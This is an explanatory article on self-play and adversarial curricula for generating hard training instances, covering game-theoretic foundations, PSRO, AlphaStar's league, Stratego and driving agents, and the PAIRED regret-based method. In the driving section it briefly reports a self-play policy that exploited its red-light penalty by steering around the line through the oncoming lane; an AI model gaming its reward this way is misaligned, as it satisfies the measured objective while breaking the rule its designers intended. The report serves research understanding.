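# Self-play and adversarial curricula as generators of hard training instances

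## Hard instances, learners and the adversaries that find them

Most machine-learning systems train on problems that people collected or wrote beforehand. Self-play and adversarial curricula instead supply problems that depend on the system being trained. In self-play, the opponent or problem-setter is the system itself, a copy of it or an earlier version, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself. An adversarial curriculum is a changing sequence of problems that a program picks because the current system does badly on them. Researchers have used these methods for board games, simulated robots, image classifiers, optimisation problems on graphs and, more recently, language models training on mathematics and programming.

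An *instance* is a single concrete problem, such as a maze, a board position, a graph or a theorem. The *learner* is the system that trains to solve instances, and the *generator* is whatever chooses or builds them. Depending on the subfield, authors call the learner a student, protagonist, victim or solver, and the generator a teacher, adversary, proposer, challenger or conjecturer.

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (W. Daniel Hillis, 1990) describes an early experiment that shows the mechanism on a small problem. Hillis bred sorting programs on a parallel computer alongside a population of test cases, selecting programs that sorted well and test cases that exposed errors in the programs.

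### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison names two positions in a row of numbers, and the network swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. Because the list doesn't depend on the numbers, engineers can build it into a circuit. Sorting four numbers takes five comparisons. The first two each put one pair in order, the next two move the smallest number to one end and the largest to the other, and the last puts the middle two in order.

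A sorting network that correctly sorts every string of zeros and ones will sort any numbers, so a four-input network needs only 16 tests. Without its fifth comparison, it still sorts 12 of the 16 strings but fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. A 16-input network needs 2^16, or 65,536, tests.

Hillis chose 16 inputs because that case had a history of surprises. In 1962 Bose and Nelson gave a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that no smaller one existed. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 Green found one with 60. Green's network is still the smallest known, but nobody has proved it is minimal. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) settled the exact minimum only for 11 and 12 inputs.

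Hillis first ran the experiment without an adversary. He placed 65,536 candidate networks on a grid, each with between 60 and 120 comparisons, and scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly. The better half then bred with near neighbours, with occasional random mutations, for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 comparisons. Hillis saw two problems. A few equally good designs took over the grid, and progress stopped because any further improvement first required a change for the worse. Also, after the first few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

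In the second version the tests evolved too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs, scored by how many of them the network at the same grid point failed. When a large family of networks with a common flaw spread across the grid, parasites that hit the flaw multiplied, and the family lost its advantage. Each network now needed only a few tests per generation, so each generation took less computation. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best produced a network with 61 comparisons.

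That beat the simulation without parasites and the published networks of 1964 and early 1969, but used one more comparison than Green's network. However, Hillis seeded the population with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the best networks for 16 inputs, so evolution had to find only the other 29. He also described the runs with parasites as consistently better and faster, but didn't give the number of runs or the spread of their results. The experiment is good evidence that evolving tests can rescue a stalled search, though only weak evidence of how large the gain usually is.

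Other researchers applied the scheme to other problems, including the travelling salesman problem, as *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* notes. It did not always work. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses one failure, disengagement, in which one population gets so far ahead of the other that the scores stop guiding either.

### Worst case and average case

Average-case performance is measured over a stated distribution of instances, and worst-case performance on the single worst instance in a stated set. The two can differ greatly, and sorting networks are an extreme example. Parberry's *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* starts from the known fact that for every unsorted string of zeros and ones, there is a network that sorts all strings except that one. With 16 inputs, such a network sorts 99.998 per cent of the strings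 but is still not a correct sorting network. A thousand random tests would miss the flaw about 98.5 per cent of the time.

An adversary makes the learner meet the bad case more often. Under random testing, the one bad string turns up once in 65,536 draws. In a population of parasites, a parasite that carries the string scores a point that its rivals don't, so it leaves more offspring. Within some generations the string becomes common near the flawed network, and networks with the flaw then breed less.

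The adversary still has to find the string, which can take a lot of computation. Parberry proved that checking whether a network sorts every input is co-NP-complete, even for fairly shallow networks. A failing input is quick to confirm, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. Because this search can be hard, *robustness* means good performance on the worst cases within a stated set of instances, against an attacker of stated strength. The *attacker budget* is the computation, queries or time that the attacker may use in the search.

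Complexity theorists have thought for decades about how hard it is to find hard problems. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, described several worlds, any of which might be ours. In each, Professor Grouse tries to humiliate the young Gauss with problems Gauss cannot solve. The solutions must be easy to check, since Grouse has to show the class an answer afterwards. In the world called Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding them is intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one he cannot solve in a month. In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to produce, but nobody can produce them together with their solutions, so Grouse cannot show the class an answer after stumping Gauss.

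A generator of training problems can run into either difficulty. It may need more computation to find hard problems as the learner improves, or it may produce hard problems for which nobody can supply the answers needed for marking. But Impagliazzo's worlds concern the best possible algorithms on ever larger problems, and a particular half-trained neural network may have weaknesses that take much less computation to find.

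### The learner and the generator as players

When a network fails a test, the network loses a point and the parasite gains one. This is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) represents such a game as a single matrix A. Let each row be an action available to the learner and each column an instance the generator can pose. The entry in row i and column j is the learner's payoff. The learner chooses rows to maximise this payoff, and the generator chooses columns to minimise it. Either player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, x for the learner's rows and y for the generator's columns. The learner's expected payoff is then xᵀAy, the average of the matrix entries weighted by the probability of each combination.

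John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem for these games:

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

On the left, the learner commits to a mix first and the generator picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the generator commits first. Moving second can never hurt a player, so the left side cannot exceed the right. When both players may randomise, the two sides are equal, so moving second brings no advantage. The number v is the value of the game.

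Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977, applies the theorem to algorithms and inputs. The payoff is now a cost, usually running time, so the learner minimises and the generator maximises. Shah, in *Game Theory*, writes it as

min_R max_p T(R, p) = max_P min_d T(d, P)

where R is a randomised algorithm, p a single problem instance, P a probability distribution over instances, d a deterministic algorithm and T the expected running time. In words, the best guarantee that any randomised algorithm can give on its worst instance equals the average time of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of instances. Suppose there are two algorithms and two inputs, with these running times in seconds:

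| | Input I | Input J |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1 | 4 |
| Algorithm B | 3 | 2 |

A learner that always runs the same algorithm can guarantee 3 seconds at best, by choosing B. A learner that runs A a quarter of the time and B otherwise averages 2.5 seconds on I (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3) and also 2.5 on J (¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2). A generator that always poses the same input can force at most 2 seconds, by choosing J, because the learner will respond with B. If it poses I and J equally often, both algorithms average 2.5 seconds. Neither side can guarantee itself a better average, so 2.5 seconds is the value of the game.

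For any input distribution, the best average that a deterministic algorithm can achieve is a lower bound on what randomised algorithms can guarantee. This is the easy half of Yao's principle. The full principle adds that some distribution makes the bound exact. The lecture notes *Minimax Principle* separate the two and warn that the equality fails in some models of computation.

It is not enough for a generator to work out the hardest distribution once and keep serving it. In the table, algorithm A does exactly as well as B, or any blend of the two, on the equal mix of I and J. A learner that trains on that mix may well end up always running A, which takes 4 seconds on J. The generator has to detect this and send more of J.

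Shah proves the minimax theorem with such a back-and-forth. The learner assigns a weight to each of its n actions, chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights, and lowers the weights of those that do badly. In every round the generator replies with the worst instance for the learner's current mix. After T rounds, the learner's total reward is below that of the best single action by at most order √(T ln n), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Now suppose the right side of the theorem exceeded the left by some gap δ. The learner would receive at most the left-hand value in each round, while the best single action would have averaged at least the right-hand value, so the total shortfall would be at least δT. For large T, δT exceeds any bound of order √(T ln n), so there can be no gap.

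The proof describes a small adversarial curriculum, but its guarantee covers the run of rounds as a whole, not the learner's final mix. It also needs a weight for every row. With 16 inputs there are 120 possible comparisons, so sequences of 60 comparisons alone would take up about 10^125 rows. Practical methods replace the list of weights with a neural network or an evolving population, and the proof no longer covers them.

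### Policies, returns and regret

Many of the learners in later work use reinforcement learning, which doesn't show the learner the right answer. The learner observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, then observes the new situation and acts again. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, often with later rewards counted for less. After many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. In a maze, the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Each maze is one instance, usually called a *level* in reinforcement learning. If the learner trains on small random mazes and is then tested on large hand-made ones without further training, its performance on the large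 mazes is called *zero-shot transfer*.

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the learner in the table always runs A, the generator's best response is J.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the table, the equilibrium pairs the learner's quarter-and-three-quarters mix with the generator's equal mix. Etessami shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that achieve the minimax value.

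A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best response to it gains beyond the value of the game. Always running A has an exploitability of 1.5 seconds (4 minus 2.5), always running B has 0.5 seconds, and the equilibrium mix has zero.

*Regret* is the best return achievable on an instance minus the learner's own return on it. With running times, it is the time the learner wastes: 2 seconds for B on input I, 2 seconds for A on input J, and nothing otherwise. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret over all instances is smallest. Here that means running A and B equally often, which wastes 1 second on average on either input. But the equal mix takes 3 seconds on J, against 2.5 for the equilibrium mix, so a generator that looks for high regret and one that looks for sheer difficulty push the learner towards different behaviour. (In Shah's proof the same word has another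 meaning, the shortfall against the best single action over a whole sequence of rounds.)

*Domain randomisation* means training on instances drawn at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the learner's ability. If J comes up once in a hundred draws, A averages 1.03 seconds and B 2.99. The learner will settle on A because its average is lower, even though A has the worst possible result on J.

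*Learnability* is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on an instance. It is highest when p is one half and falls to zero for instances the learner never solves or always solves, such as the tests that had become too easy in the first version of the sorting experiment.

In an *arms race*, each side's improvement puts new training pressure on the other. In *cycling*, new strategies beat recent ones but lose to older ones, so nothing improves overall. The two can look alike during a run. Hillis could tell them apart because his problem has an external test, in which anyone can run a finished network on all 65,536 strings and count its comparisons. Many games have no such test. *Curriculum collapse* is a generator's decline into repetitive, degenerate or useless problems.

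Researchers disagree about what this kind of training yields and have given four main answers. The first is that learners that train against themselves or a varied population approach play that no opponent can exploit. The second is that learners and environments that keep posing new challenges to each other can grow more complex without end. The third is that training teaches something useful only while the generator matches the difficulty to what the learner can currently manage. The fourth is that adversarial training protects a learner only against attackers no stronger than the one it trained on.

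## The case that self-play and population training approach unexploitable play

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can gain from any weakness in the learner's strategy. An opponent that keeps training should eventually find the weakness, and the learner then loses until it changes. Supporters of self-play argue that this pressure ends only at a Nash equilibrium, where no weakness is left. Self-play also raises the difficulty without anyone having to design it. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the learner's opponents improve as the learner does.

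An equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds against every opponent, including those that never appeared in training, but it doesn't ensure large wins. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability will break even on average against both a world champion and a child who always plays rock.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the value of the game is 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each of the three actions with probability 1/3.

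Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors always trains a best response to its own latest version. Version one plays rock, version two plays paper, version three plays scissors, and version four plays rock again, so more training only repeats the cycle. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of results against the latest opponent would show steady success. But every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

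Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, makes one change. Each player now chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. If both players start with rock and follow the same rule, they share one history. After the first round it contains only rock, so both play paper. After the second it is half rock and half paper. Against that mix paper earns ½ per game, scissors 0 and rock −½, so both play paper again. After the third round paper and scissors tie at ⅓ each. If ties go to the action that the player did *not* just use, the first nine rounds look like this:

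| Round | Action | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response to the average earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |

The last column is the exploitability of the average, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the action in each round still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, and an opponent who knew the next action would win every time. To benefit from the convergence, a player has to play the average by picking at random from its past actions.

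Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but her theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge quickly. If ties go to the action just used, the best response in this example still earns 3/10 per game after ten rounds, instead of 1/10.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past strategy the same weight, however bad it was. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, works out the weights instead. Their running example was a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to put the sensors that might detect it. The algorithm goes as follows:

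1. Give each player a small set of strategies, and write down the payoff for every pairing in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which only these strategies exist.
3. For each player, compute a best response to the other's equilibrium mix, searching *all* the strategies in the full game.
4. If neither best response gains anything over the value of the table, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies to the table and go back to step 2.

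In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm might start with only rock in its table. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play only paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each equally often. No response gains anything against that mix, so the algorithm stops. Exploitability is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the third, so it doesn't have to fall at every step.

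The algorithm had to add every action to its table here, but often it doesn't. If the game had a hundred more actions that each lost to rock, paper and scissors, none would ever be a best response, and the table would still stop at three actions.

The stopping condition is correct because it restates the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm must meet this condition in a finite game because every earlier round adds at least one new strategy. If it stops early, the sum of the two players' best-response gains still bounds the exploitability of each mix. For example, if one player's best response gains 0.1 over the value of the table and the other's gains 0.05, neither mix has an exploitability above 0.15.

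All of this depends on the best responses in step 3 being exact. If the search only approximates them, it may find no gain even when one exists. Any gain it finds is a lower bound on the true gain, which could be much larger.

Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) approximated them with deep reinforcement learning, a method they called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The table now lists whole neural-network policies, starting with one that acts at random, and its payoffs are estimated from simulated games. A component called the meta-strategy solver uses the table to assign each policy a probability, and this distribution is the *meta-strategy*. A new policy then trains over many games, each against an opponent drawn from the meta-strategy. When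 training ends, it joins the population, and further simulations fill in its row and column.

Several older methods correspond to particular choices of meta-strategy. Putting all the weight on the previous policy gives the repeated best response that cycled above. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to give every policy at least a small probability, because a policy that trains only against the equilibrium mix never reaches the parts of the game that the mix avoids. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) also finds ample evidence that responding to the equilibrium isn't always the best way to discover new strategies.

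PSRO's published pseudocode runs one epoch after another without the stopping condition. According to *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024), each new policy is commonly trained for a fixed number of updates. If the new policy fails to beat the population, the population may be close to equilibrium, or the training may have been too short.

Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has only six cards, so a computer can work out exact best responses. They compared PSRO and a faster parallel version of it with neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that trains a network to imitate its own average behaviour. The two new methods approached equilibrium faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Yet the new methods won more against a fixed set of poker programs, so ranking the methods by winnings alone would have favoured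 the more exploitable players.

The same paper has evidence that training against a population makes learners less dependent on the opponent they trained with. In a laser-tag game, the researchers trained pairs of players together, then swapped partners between separate runs. With ordinary independent learning, the players' combined reward fell by 34 per cent on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. With the parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5 and 15 per cent. This tests how well a learner copes with unfamiliar players trained in the same way, which is easier than facing an opponent built to beat it.

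### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trains a single neural network through self-play, without a population. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a tree search uses these outputs to explore hundreds of continuations, focusing on the promising ones. The more the search explores a move, the more likely the program is to play it. After the game, training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the actual result. The updated network plays the next games against itself.

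AlphaZero therefore always trains against its latest version, the method that failed in rock-paper-scissors. This should work better in chess and Go because both players see the whole board, so an optimal strategy exists that doesn't need to randomise. Each update is also a small step towards what a deeper search recommends, rather than a jump to a complete counter-strategy. But neither fact proves that the training converges.

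Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The match measured AlphaZero's strength against only one opponent, which had not trained to beat it. Strong Go programs have since lost to opponents trained to beat them.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is harder for plain self-play. Two players build armies in real time, neither sees most of what the other is doing, and a surprise attack can beat an unprepared opponent. Players also choose among three races with different units. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from a large set of recorded games, then trained in a league that contained three kinds of learner and frozen copies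 of earlier learners.

The training was meant to produce the *main agents*, one for each race. They played 35 per cent of their games in self-play and 50 per cent against frozen players from across the league. The other 15 per cent were against old main agents they could no longer beat and exploiters that had once beaten them. Frozen copies of the main agents were added to the league at regular intervals, but the main agents themselves were never restarted.

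The league also had one *main exploiter* for each race, trained only to beat the main agents. Exploiters that won too rarely to learn first trained against older copies of those agents. Once an exploiter beat the main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the league froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network so that it could find another flaw.

*League exploiters*, two for each race, trained against every frozen player to find a strategy that no player in the league could counter. Their frozen copies also joined the league, and each time a copy was added, the exploiter had a one-in-four chance of being reset.

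An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. It can rely on a single trick, and the main agents then have to learn the answer to it. In the terms of double oracle, a main exploiter is an approximate best response to the current main agents, and a league exploiter is an approximate best response to a mix of the whole population. The league never computes an equilibrium, however. It chooses opponents by a simpler rule, called prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_B is the learner's probability of beating the frozen player B, the learner meets B with probability

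P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. One choice of f is (1 − x)^k, which favours the opponents that the learner loses to, more strongly for larger k. Another is x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength and has the same form as learnability. Suppose the learner beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. With k = 2, the first rule picks them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of games. The second picks them in 18, 50 and 32 per cent. Neither rule wastes games on an opponent the learner always beats. The first pays most attention to an opponent the learner never beats, and the second ignores it.

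The full run used twelve learners for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in shorter runs, on one map and with one race. Adding the two kinds of exploiter improved the main agents' ratings and the whole league's results against leagues without exploiters. Agents trained by self-play alone reached a high rating but forgot more, losing more often to their own earlier versions. Performance dropped sharply without the human recordings, so the league's success isn't evidence that self-play can master StarCraft from scratch.

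The final agents played anonymously on the game's public server, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see at once. They reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. Those games measured average strength against people who didn't know what they were facing and had little chance to study it. The comparison between leagues comes closer to measuring exploitability, but it covers only strategies that other leagues had found.

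### Stratego and the value of hidden information

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A player that behaves predictably reveals its pieces' ranks, so good players have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which used self-play with an added term meant to steer it to an approximate Nash equilibrium. DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

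Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, went further with Ataraxos, a program that learned without human games or a league. The researchers dealt with cycling by penalising the policy for moving too far from random play and by limiting the size of each update. In rock-paper-scissors, such a penalty can make a policy spiral in to the centre instead of circling endlessly. Too strong a penalty harms the policy, so they reduced both the penalty and the update size during training. When they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

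During play, Ataraxos also guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times over, plays each candidate move forward from those guesses, and adjusts its policy for that one decision. Training the policy took 163 million games and a week on 16 graphics processors. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train, and the main training run used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. This match is more informative than most against humans because Niemeijer could look for a weakness and keep attacking it. The games ran over three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played another 40 games against the program and won 2. In Barrage, a version with 8 pieces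 per side, the program won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players.

If Ataraxos had a flaw that a great player could spot and use within 20 games, Niemeijer would probably have found it. But the human results don't measure exploitability, and there could still be a flaw that people wouldn't think of. A learning attacker could play millions of games against a frozen copy to look for one. Nobody can compute an exact best response the way Lanctot and colleagues did for Leduc poker, because there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces.

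Plain self-play has also done well in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs, with rewards based only on winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. Together with Ataraxos, this suggests that a league like AlphaStar's isn't necessary for beating the best humans, even when much of the game is hidden. Neither set of matches tested whether a league would leave fewer weaknesses.

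### Driving, where the theorem no longer applies

Driving is not zero-sum, because two drivers who crash both lose. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, nevertheless trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them on a map. Each has its own destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network sees the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with road users whose tendencies it doesn't know. This provides some of the variety of a league while training only one network. A full run covers 1.6 billion km and takes under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

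The researchers then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier result on each, including results from systems built only for that benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers judged only five of those to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest came from scenarios that began with a collision already under way, or from simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car. These benchmarks measure zero-shot transfer to other people's maps and traffic, including routes recorded from human drivers, but they don't include an opponent that searches for the policy's mistakes.

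In its own simulator, the policy also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average roughly 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable, because every other road user in the simulator was a copy of the same network with its settings adjusted for safety. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also say that claims about real roads must wait for methods of transferring the policy out of simulation.

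Testing a driving policy only among copies of itself can miss a serious weakness. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play with fixed rewards for 100 billion steps. The policies almost never caused collisions among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, they caused about ten times as many, and the rate didn't steadily improve during training. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GIGAFLOW's varied reward weights with solving this problem, although the runs that showed the gap didn't use them.

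Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, did use varied weights, but their two policies scored only 30 and 29 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and they trained on a map of Tartu instead of the CARLA maps, with 57 to 630 years of driving experience against GIGAFLOW's 9,500. The result shows that GIGAFLOW's method is hard to reproduce at a smaller scale, not that the method fails. The better of the two policies hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's. Much of its trouble was with traffic rules. In training, a red light was a line across the incoming lane with a penalty for crossing it, and the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Other cars gained nothing by punishing this, so self-play did not discourage it.

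A deeper difficulty is that a game that isn't zero-sum can have several incompatible equilibria. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, because no driver gains by switching alone. Self-play can settle on either, so a policy may learn to keep left, which works among its copies but is dangerous in France. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with people's. They added 30 minutes of recorded human driving to pull the policy towards human habits, and the resulting policies could coordinate with recorded human drivers they had not seen in training.

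## The case for generating environments by regret

Self-play makes opponents harder as the learner improves, but a learner can also fail because of the setting, such as a maze with a layout it has never seen. A maze has no opponent to expose this weakness, so a separate generator has to find such mazes.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this problem *unsupervised environment design*. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, called free parameters, and a generator sets them. In a maze, the free parameters might be the positions of the walls, the goal and the learner's starting point. Each complete setting is one level. The developer determines which levels are possible, and the generator sets how often each comes up, based on the learner's current policy.

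Supporters of using regret argue that the generator should look for levels where the learner's return falls furthest below the best achievable return. This excludes both impossible levels and levels the learner has already mastered, because the learner could not do better on either.

### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

Decision theorists have long studied how to choose an action when the possible states of the world are known but their probabilities are not. Dennis and colleagues treated choosing a policy as this kind of problem, with levels as the states of the world, and matched three ways of generating levels to three classical decision rules.

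Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all states as equally likely and picks the action with the best average outcome. Domain randomisation with a uniform distribution follows this rule. Wald's maximin rule picks the action whose worst outcome is best. It corresponds to worst-case generation, in which an adversary's reward rises as the learner's falls. Savage's rule is minimax regret.

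Suppose there are three levels, with best achievable returns of 1.0 on the easy one, 0.7 on the hard one and 0 on the unsolvable one. The learner can end up with either of two policies:

| | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Policy 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both policies earn 0 at worst, so maximin ranks them equally. An adversary that follows this rule can also keep posing the unsolvable level, which teaches the learner nothing. With equal weights on the levels, policy 2 has the better average, 0.5 against 0.33. But random generation rarely produces easy and hard levels in equal numbers. If 90 per cent of levels are easy and 5 per cent are hard, policy 1 averages 0.90 and policy 2 only 0.755. Policy 1 has the higher average whenever easy levels are more than 3.5 times as common as hard ones. Minimax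 regret picks policy 2 however rare the hard level is, because policy 2 gives up only 0.2 on the easy level, while policy 1 gives up 0.7 on the hard one.

Dennis and colleagues also constructed a case in which no weighting of the levels gives a safe policy the highest average score. The safe policy earns 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success. Each of five risky policies fails on a different level, earning 0, and earns 100 on the other four. Whatever the weights, at least one risky policy averages 80 or more. Minimax regret favours the safe policy, because its largest regret is 25 and each risky policy's is 100.

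That result depends on the learner using a single policy. If it picks one of the risky policies at random before each attempt, it averages 80 on every level. Its regret is then 20, which is lower than the safe policy's, but it fails one attempt in five.

The same authors proved a general version of the claim that minimax regret favours success. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every return counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure.
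- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, every minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. If the gap is C, the policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret below C everywhere, because on any level it and the best policy for that level either both succeed or both fail. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least C there, so it can't be a minimax regret policy.

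The second condition is stricter than it looks, and the mazes in Dennis and colleagues' experiments don't meet it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Reaching the goal at step M of an episode of at most T steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and failing earns 0. Rewards for success therefore range from almost 1 down to 0.1, a spread of 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure. The third condition fails whenever two levels look identical to the learner but require different actions.

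### PAIRED

To calculate regret exactly, a generator would need the best possible policy for every level. Dennis and colleagues replaced that policy with a second learner. They called the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The *protagonist* is the learner that the developer wants to train, the *antagonist* is the second learner, and the *adversary* is the network that builds levels. Each round goes as follows:

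1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it works on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles, placing the learner's start, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist towards a higher estimate, and the protagonist towards a lower one.

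An adversary rewarded by regret earns 0 on an unsolvable maze because both learners earn 0, whereas a worst-case adversary earns most by walling off the goal. Suppose the protagonist fails on two solvable mazes, with a limit of 250 steps. If the antagonist solves one in 25 steps, it and the regret-based adversary each earn 0.91. If it solves the other in 100 steps, they each earn 0.64. The adversary therefore earns most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist has learned that maze, the difference between the learners' rewards shrinks, and the adversary has to build a harder maze to earn anything.

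Dennis and colleagues trained each method five times and gave every trained learner ten attempts at each of several test mazes. On the hardest two, which a person had designed, the success rates were as follows:

| | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage covers 50 attempts, so PAIRED solved Labyrinth 20 times and Maze 9 times. The attempts came from only five training runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the other methods hardly ever solved these mazes, and only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer and longer solvable paths during training. A population version of the worst-case adversary, meant as a stand-in for the earlier system POET, did about as well during training as domain randomisation. Still, PAIRED's learner failed most attempts at both mazes, so it is far from solving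 every solvable maze.

Another experiment trained a simulated one-legged hopper while an adversary pushed on its joints. Once a worst-case adversary could push with full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength but had to leave the antagonist able to hop, and the resulting policy performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

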